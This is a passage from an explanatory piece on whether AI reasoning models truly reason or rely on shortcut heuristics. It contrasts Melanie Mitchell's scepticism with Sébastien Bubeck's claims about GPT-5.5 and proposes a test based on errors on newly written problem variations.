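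Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly argues that models may develop huge "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, instead of more efficient mental models of a situation, according to the National Education Policy Center. Enough of these shortcuts could produce excellent average scores along with strange failures on small variations, which is what many of the tests have found. Mitchell agrees that reasoning models get better results, but she wants them to get the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them when answers are hard to check.

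Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would. He told Quanta Magazine that the failures Apple's researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. The strongest support for his view comes from AI models' mathematical proofs, which go well beyond small variations of familiar exercises. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, told the magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

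Bubeck has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the article reports no new experiment that supports his claim about the Apple study. Even if he is right, his claim concerns long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, not questions that mislead models by looking familiar. GPT-5.5 still mistook new games for Breakout and was misled by more than half of the questions with impossible premises.

The sceptics' theory of "approximate retrieval" can describe almost any success if it includes retrieving techniques and combining them into a new proof. To be testable, it has to predict something a model shouldn't be able to do. One reasonable prediction is that models will keep making more errors on newly written variations than on equally difficult questions with no familiar original, even as their scores on hard problems rise. If the strongest models closed that gap on unpublished variations,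 Bubeck's reading would become much more convincing.
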